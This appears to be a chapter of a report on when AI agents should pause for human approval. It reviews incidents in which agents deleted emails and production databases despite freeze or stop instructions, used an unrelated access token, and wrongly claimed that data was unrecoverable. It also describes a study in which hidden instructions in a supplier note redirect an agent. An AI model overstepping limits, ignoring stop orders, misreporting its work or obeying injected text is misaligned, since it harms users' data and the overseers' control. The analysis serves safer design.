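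Researchers could learn more by linking approvals to what happens afterward. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* proposes comparing how often developers undo changes that had a plan file with how often they undo similar changes that did not.

Coding agents make some important decisions without asking for approval. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes how a program scores answers, so that it accepts similar answers when it should accept only exact matches. The existing tests still pass, but the score now means something else. The evidence for such a choice may be scattered across a long record of messages, commands and files. To collect real examples, Sun and colleagues looked for moments when users objected to something the agent had already done, then tested whether other models could have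 pointed out the decision beforehand. This method misses decisions that users never noticed.

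## Cases in which a plan ran without a checkpoint

When a coding agent deletes a live database, people soon notice, and some publish detailed accounts of what went wrong. Four of the five cases below involve AI agents and come from 2025 and 2026. The fifth, from 2012, involves ordinary trading software, and is included because an official investigation established what happened.

Failures like these can come from a bad plan, a good plan badly carried out, an instruction to wait that nothing enforced, or a checkpoint that a person approved without proper review. An *instruction to wait* is text telling an agent to pause, and it works only while the model still has the text and follows it. An *enforced stop* is a barrier outside the model that holds even if the model loses or ignores the instruction, such as software that blocks a command until a person approves it, or an account that lacks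 permission to delete anything.

### An inbox and a code freeze

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked the agent to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request, which Willison (2026) reproduces, included the words "don't action until I tell you to". A checkpoint could have required her approval of the suggestions before the agent deleted anything, but she had only this instruction.

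The agent started deleting messages. Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes, each time in different words. It kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on and shut the agent down.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new material, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, according to readers, the software has a built-in command for this, the plain message "stop". If they were right, Yue's longer messages may have reached the model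 as ordinary text. An emergency stop is much less useful if people have to remember its exact wording while they panic.

It is unclear how much mail she lost permanently. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

Yue blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at an industry conference and warned of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm.

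The agent apologised and wrote her rule into a file that survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still only an instruction. Yan cites the incident to distinguish instructions from enforced boundaries. The developers' guide to OpenClaw's approval feature describes an enforced boundary. A person can allow one exact command to run once, and the software refuses to run it if it changes after the request.

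The Replit case in July 2025 had a similar cause. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application over 12 days with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025) and had declared a freeze on all changes. But the agent could still alter the live database, and a checkpoint could have been placed before that step.

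On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted that database, according to Tom's Hardware. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. The agent told him that the data was gone forever and that he could not restore an earlier version. Lemkin tried to restore one anyway and got his data back, according to the blogger Jack Vanlightly.

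Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The company also began automatically separating the development database from the live one. This enforces a stop without requiring anyone's approval, so an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy, provided it has no other route to the live data.

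### A deletion that nobody requested

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system used for testing. Its instructions included a rule against guessing. Another rule, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. That rule did not mention stored data.

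The agent found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token (a kind of password for programs) from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data.

Railway was the natural place for a checkpoint, and its website already offered some protection. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the person could undo it until then. But Railway deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the same command directly to its systems.

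The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups kept in the same volume, and the latest other backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct their records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data.

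Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". (A system prompt is the standing set of instructions a model receives.) Abdelwahab acknowledged the gap in Railway's protection and wrote that its software had not made it obvious which kind of token to choose. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online thought Crane himself was at fault.

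Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whether a person or software requests it. The delay makes an otherwise irreversible step reversible for two days, but it is not a checkpoint, because the deletion goes ahead unless someone objects. Two days would have been enough for Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes. It might not be enough for the clinic, where swapped dates could go unnoticed until the first patient arrived on the wrong day.

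### A proposal that "looked logical"

A checkpoint might have saved Yue, Lemkin and Crane, who never had the chance to refuse the first deletion. Alexey Grigorev did have that chance, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

In February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He had a sensible four-stage plan to run the new version at a separate address before switching the main address over to it. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of them in a *state file*. Claude advised him to keep the website separate from the infrastructure of his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

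Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating everything again. He saw a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why. His check caught the problem, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and went to get the state file.

The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current one with it, and Grigorev did not notice. Later it said it would delete the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought that "looked logical" and let it continue. But the command deletes everything the state file describes, and the file now described the real course platform, so the agent deleted the platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic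 backups disappeared with it.

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a checkpoint at which someone approved the plan too readily. Grigorev read the proposal, could have stopped it and judged it acceptable. But the checkpoint was incomplete. In his timeline, he describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's own request for confirmation. Without that option, Terraform would have listed everything it was about to delete and waited for him to type "yes". A long list had alerted him earlier that evening, so another might have done the same. The agent gave a good reason for the method in one sentence but did not say what the command would delete.

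AWS found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database after 24 hours. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick answer, he had paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill.

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his own fault. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file started the problem, but the final command became dangerous only when the agent put the file back.

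Grigorev has since gone back to using the agent as an advisor for Terraform. It can write a plan, but he reviews it and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, and a program now restores a copy of the database every night to test the backup. The backup may be a more dependable safeguard than his review, since it does not require him to notice a problem late in the evening.

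### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. It concerns a broker that had to update its trading software before a new stock exchange programme began on 1 August 2012.

Knight planned to copy the new code to eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July. The new code would replace Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003, and reuse the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. The SEC concluded that such a check could have prevented what followed.

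When the market opened, orders reaching the eighth server switched on Power Peg. Knight had moved part of the old function in 2005 without retesting it, so Power Peg no longer stopped once it had filled an order. In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Almost immediately, senior staff saw unexpected holdings accumulating. But their monitoring software did not display the limits for comparison, and nothing halted trading automatically. Technicians tried to find the fault while the system was running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

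No backup could reverse the completed trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC took action against the firm, not the technician, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). The case was the agency's first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

A person could have checked eight servers in the days before the launch. Once trading began, nobody could have approved millions of orders one by one, so the enforced stop had to be automatic, such as a limit on the firm's total exposure. Knight also had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system, so even people who saw the problem kept trying to repair it.

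### Which kind of check fits which failure

Most of the cases involve more than one kind of failure, so choosing the main one takes some judgement.

| Case | Main failure | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Instruction to wait that nothing enforced | Messages that did not stop the agent |
| Replit | Instruction to wait that nothing enforced | Access to the live database during a freeze |
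| PocketOS | Bad plan, which the agent made during the task | Unenforced rules; a token with too much access |
| Grigorev | Proposal that a person waved through | Confirmation switched off; shared infrastructure |
| Knight Capital | Good plan badly carried out | No second check; no automatic limit |

Plan approval would have helped little in several of these cases. Knight's plan covered all eight servers, so a manager would have been right to approve it. At PocketOS, a plan for the original task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent chose to delete one only after it ran into a problem. A request for approval just before the deletion would have given Crane a chance to stop it. But Grigorev had a similar chance and let the command run, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

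Enforced stops can fail too. According to Crane, a Cursor team member admitted in December 2025 that the tool's plan mode had a critical bug. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. Railway's protection worked on its website but not on the route agents were more likely to take. A useful test of a stop is therefore to try the forbidden action by every available route, with no instruction telling the agent to avoid it.

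A checkpoint may also not cover the account an agent uses. In December 2025, an incident disrupted a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee quoted by The Stack said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon called the incident user error, involving a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could happen with any tool. The accounts differ on whether AI was to blame, but either way the usual approval step was missing. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

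### How far to trust the case reports

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble, so the rate could be one harmful run in ten thousand or one in a hundred million. New reports keep appearing, such as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

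Case reports also leave out checks that caught an error and checks that found nothing wrong. If Grigorev had typed "no", he would have had little reason to write about it, and a manager who spends half an hour confirming that the records are fine does not make the news. For the rule on irreversible steps, case reports can therefore help people estimate the possible loss, but not the chance of an error or the chance that a check would catch it.

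Many of the accounts come from people or companies with something to gain. Cyera sells protection against the damage it counts. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Railway was defending its product. The accounts also conflict on basic facts. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment, while Abdelwahab wrote that a narrower kind of token already existed. Grigorev's account is more convincing about fault because he blames himself. The SEC could investigate Knight's internal systems, but its order is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

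The agents' own explanations deserve particular caution, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation after the event, which may not describe what caused the action. This applies to the list of broken rules that Crane presented as his agent's written confession. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored, which Lemkin could check by trying.

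Early versions of a story also tend to last. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry based on news reports, lists significant data loss, although Railway later reported a full recovery. Crawford said that Yue's agent had deleted her entire inbox, but at least one command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep. The AI Incident Database links five reports to the Replit deletion, but press coverage relied heavily on Lemkin's posts, so the articles are not all independent accounts.

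Hindsight makes the right place for a check look more obvious than it was. Before the market opened on the day of the Knight disaster, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error involving Power Peg. The SEC called the emails a potential opportunity to fix the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Whether they should have stood out depends partly on how many similar emails arrived on ordinary mornings.

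One way to reduce this bias is to ask whether someone could have chosen the checkpoint without knowing the outcome. A checkpoint before deleting a live database passes this test, because the deletion is dangerous whatever the reason for it. Choosing checks only from past accidents is less reliable. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when test data reached live trading. It restricted the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

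## Published rules and responsibility for the outcome

Railway began delaying deletions and Amazon made peer review mandatory after something went wrong. Developers, lawmakers and payment companies have also written general rules on when an agent must wait for a person. These rules also affect responsibility, because someone who approves an action may later have to answer for it.

### What OpenAI tells its models

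OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. When advising a user, a model should generally give a complete answer that is ready to use, such as a whole email or code that runs, rather than a part that needs more work. But a company that builds a product on the model can change this. In one example, a tutoring service has told the model to give a student hints, one step at a time. When the student tells the model to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, OpenAI's preferred reply is another hint. The user therefore cannot always choose between a complete answer and step-by-step guidance.

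OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the main rules for the agentic setting to September 2025. The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no changes to these rules, but both updates included small edits that the notes do not describe.

The central rule is that the model and the user must share an understanding of the model's "scope of autonomy", which covers the smaller goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it has to pause. The product can settle this in advance, for example if the user has switched on automatic code changes. Otherwise the model can propose a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the model proposes a scope: flights on the given dates, three nights near Canary Wharf, local transport, a limit of $4,000, and all bookings finished within 24 hours. It then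 asks whether it may book an itinerary that fits.

This is a form of plan approval, but the user approves limits on the result and may not see the flight before the model pays for it. That suits someone who does not mind which flight they take, but a traveller who would refuse to leave at six in the morning has to remember to say so in advance.

The model must ask before going beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. An agent that followed this rule would not have deleted the storage volume at PocketOS without asking. Each scope also needs a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI recommends recording the allowed tools, the deadline and the maximum cost in a standard format. A platform that checks these entries itself could enforce some stops instead of relying on the model to follow instructions to wait.

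For destructive actions, OpenAI tells its models to prefer methods that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, they should try to limit possible damage, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run. If a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, and it should show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them.

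OpenAI also wants its models to avoid needless interruptions. It considers confirming every step impractical and warns that repeated questions about trivial actions could train users to confirm everything. When a request is vague, the model should generally assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes models that fill in missing details on their own in agentic work while carefully controlling the effects.

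These rules leave the model to judge which uncertainties are serious, which actions are trivial and what a reasonable person would want. A model that considers date formats trivial will not ask about them, which is how the damage in the clinic starts. Anthropic's Claude Code relies less on one model's judgement because it has a plan mode and, in auto mode, a second model that checks actions. But auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, so the agent could make the same mistake with the dates.

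OpenAI also acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the document.

### Rules built into products

Some products make the agent wait for the user even when the model would otherwise proceed. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to supervise actively, which OpenAI called "watch mode". It also declined some high-risk tasks.

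With Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, developers can have the agent ask a person to confirm an action, or hand back control so that the person can change the details or add information first. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Editing one action is not enough if the fault is in the plan, as it was in He and colleagues' currency task.

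Watch mode ensures that someone is present, but not that they notice mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people whose only task was to supervise agents still missed some errors. Showing users a plan offers even less protection if the system doesn't wait for them to read it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking could present a plan at the start of its work so that users could redirect it partway through. Users get a complete plan, but the model keeps working without a checkpoint for them to review it.

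Several companies now argue for fewer approval requests. Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and Anthropic and Perplexity both warned the agency about approval fatigue. Singapore's IMDA lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Requiring approval for unusual behaviour would help in a case like PocketOS, where an agent with a routine task suddenly tried to delete something.

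Another common proposal is to relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for frequent actions whose results people can check. It is riskier for rare, destructive actions, because a good record on ordinary work may include few of them. Yue's agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before it began deleting her real email.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. In her analogy, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and its reputation.

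One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected after the aircraft's speed readings became unreliable, leaving the pilots little time to understand a confusing situation.

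An approval button can put the clinic's receptionist in the same position. If she accepts the six-step plan and patients lose their appointments, both the clinic and the company that supplied the agent can point to her decision. But she did not choose the agent, could not see how it would clean the dates, and may not have had the authority to postpone the move.

Some people near a failure have real control. Grigorev overruled a warning, read the agent's proposal and could have refused it, so his acceptance of blame was fairly reasonable. It helps to ask whether the person had enough information and time to judge the request, and the power to refuse it. The technician at Knight Capital had much less control than the firm, and the SEC took action only against the firm.

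### What the approver of a plan can answer for

Supporters of plan approval can point out that it produces one record and one decision, which the approver makes before the work begins, when there is still time to ask questions. The plan also provides a standard for judging the agent afterwards. If the plan covers appointments and the agent changes billing addresses, the agent has gone beyond what the person agreed to. On the Mars rover team, the planner who signed the day's plan had to explain it to colleagues and knew they would ask about it.

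However, the person who approves a plan often cannot foresee the details. The clinic's manager, for example, cannot tell from the plan that the agent will swap the day and month. The agent may also depart from the plan, as coding agents sometimes do.

This objection limits the manager's responsibility but does not remove it. The plan told her that the clinic would delete both copies of its records, so she is responsible for not asking what would happen if the new ones were wrong. Whoever built or supplied the agent is responsible for the faulty cleaning, and whoever set it up is responsible for giving it the power to delete records. Responsibility is easier to divide if the plan states the consequences of each step and the agent needs new approval to go beyond it.

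### What single approvals can hide

Action approval could link a person more closely to a result. The approver sees the real file, recipient or amount just before the agent acts, instead of having to predict it. The log can then show who approved each action. A clinic could also have the receptionist approve messages to patients and the manager approve deletions.

Harmless-looking actions can add up to something the person would have refused. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary and the agent has permission to send files, but the request doesn't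 show that the file contains what the user wanted to keep back.

The researchers tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests. Half the requests broke the user's restrictions, some only when combined with earlier steps. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
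|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display contained the same facts as the full log, but combined the relevant ones in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". Its advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

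In ordinary use, probably far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, so real reviewers would have less reason to be suspicious, but they would also know more about their own files than these volunteers did. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that traces where each file came from, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the software could block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. As with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, an automatic check caught much of what people could not.

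A person who approves 18 actions leaves 18 records of consent and looks more responsible than someone who approved one plan, yet may have understood less about the outcome. Anyone judging an approval afterwards needs to know what the request displayed as well as which button the person pressed. At the clinic, the manager would learn very little from a request to "delete old records". A better request would also show that the agent changed the dates in 340 appointments and that nobody has compared them with the originals. If she approved the deletion after reading that, it would be fair to hold her responsible for it.

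### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect signs that it is malfunctioning
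- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The safeguards must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This offers some protection against moral crumple zones, because a company could not easily meet the requirement by appointing someone who cannot judge the system or refuse its output.

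Article 14 leaves open whether a person should approve the whole plan or individual actions. It sets a fixed checkpoint only for the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt. For other uses, a provider could arguably comply with a monitoring screen and a good stop button. But oversight of an irreversible step has to happen beforehand to be effective.

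The requirement to stay aware of overreliance may achieve little on its own. Warning the pilots who chose the poor eastern route against trusting the computer too much would not have informed them that the storms might merge.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include the three examples above. For AI in products covered by other European safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The clinic's agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it only moves appointments between programs. The clinic's patients would have to rely on other legal protections, such as data protection rules or their contract with the clinic.

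### Buying a pair of shoes

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a more detailed attempt to record who approved what. Google announced it in September 2025 as a common set of rules for purchases by AI agents. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its login standards, whose working groups are continuing to develop it. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which distinguishes approving an exact purchase from signing conditions in advance. The documentation's sample order is for one pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, at $199.

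If the user is present, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent finds the shoes and puts them in a basket. The shop creates an order and signs it digitally.
2. A separate approval screen displays the order and the payment method. The user confirms with, for example, a fingerprint.
3. The confirmation creates two signed approvals, which AP2 calls *mandates*. One tells the shop what the user agreed to buy, and the other authorises the payment.
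4. The shop and the payment companies check the mandates, complete the sale and issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a code calculated from the shop's order. If the price rises to $219 after the user has approved $199, the code no longer matches and the shop must refuse the sale. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids using a language model to run the approval screen. The agent prepares what the screen displays, but it cannot talk the user through the purchase there or tick a box on its own behalf.

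The user can also leave the agent to buy the shoes later. She then signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. They might allow one pair of these trainers, from this shop, for no more than $200. The mandates also identify the agent that may use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. The published sample lasts one hour. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the exact order and submits it with the user's conditions. Ordinary software at the shop and the payment companies then checks that the order meets those conditions.

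| | Exact purchase | Conditions signed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | These shoes from this shop at $199 | Any order that meets her conditions |
| Who signs the final order | The user | The agent |
| What the shop checks | That the order is the one she approved | That the order meets her conditions |
| Main risk for the user | Confirming without reading | Leaving out a condition that matters |

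Signed conditions resemble the standing rules that blocked less in Yan's experiment, but those rules sent most decisions back to the participants. Under AP2, a purchase that breaks a condition should fail even if nobody notices the breach.

The conditions protect the user only from problems that she and the agent thought to cover. Version 0.2 defines conditions for the seller, the items, the amount, the payment method, the date and how often the agent may pay. The sample order includes 30-day returns, but none of the standard conditions covers returns, so the agent could still buy the shoes if the shop stopped offering them. Developers can add new types of condition, but some wishes are hard to turn into a check, such as the request in AP2's documentation for two concert tickets close to the main stage. A shop that is unsure what would satisfy the user can require her to come back and confirm.

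The agent also drafts the conditions. If it misunderstands the request and enters size 6, the user has to spot the mistake on the approval screen, because size 6 will pass every later check.

AP2 deals with part of the problem that Hossain and colleagues describe. A user can set a total budget for repeated payments, and the payment companies must count earlier payments toward it. The agent also may not reuse a one-off permission for several orders. But each budget belongs to a single permission, so someone who signs five permissions has to add up the totals herself.

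If the user disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts can help show where the mistake was made. If the order was for $250, they would help identify who failed to check her limit. An order for the right shoes at $199 would be hard for her to dispute if she had approved it directly. If she had only signed conditions, the record would show that she chose the limits and the agent chose the shoes. AP2 does not specify how to resolve disputes, so banks, card networks and courts still have to decide who pays.
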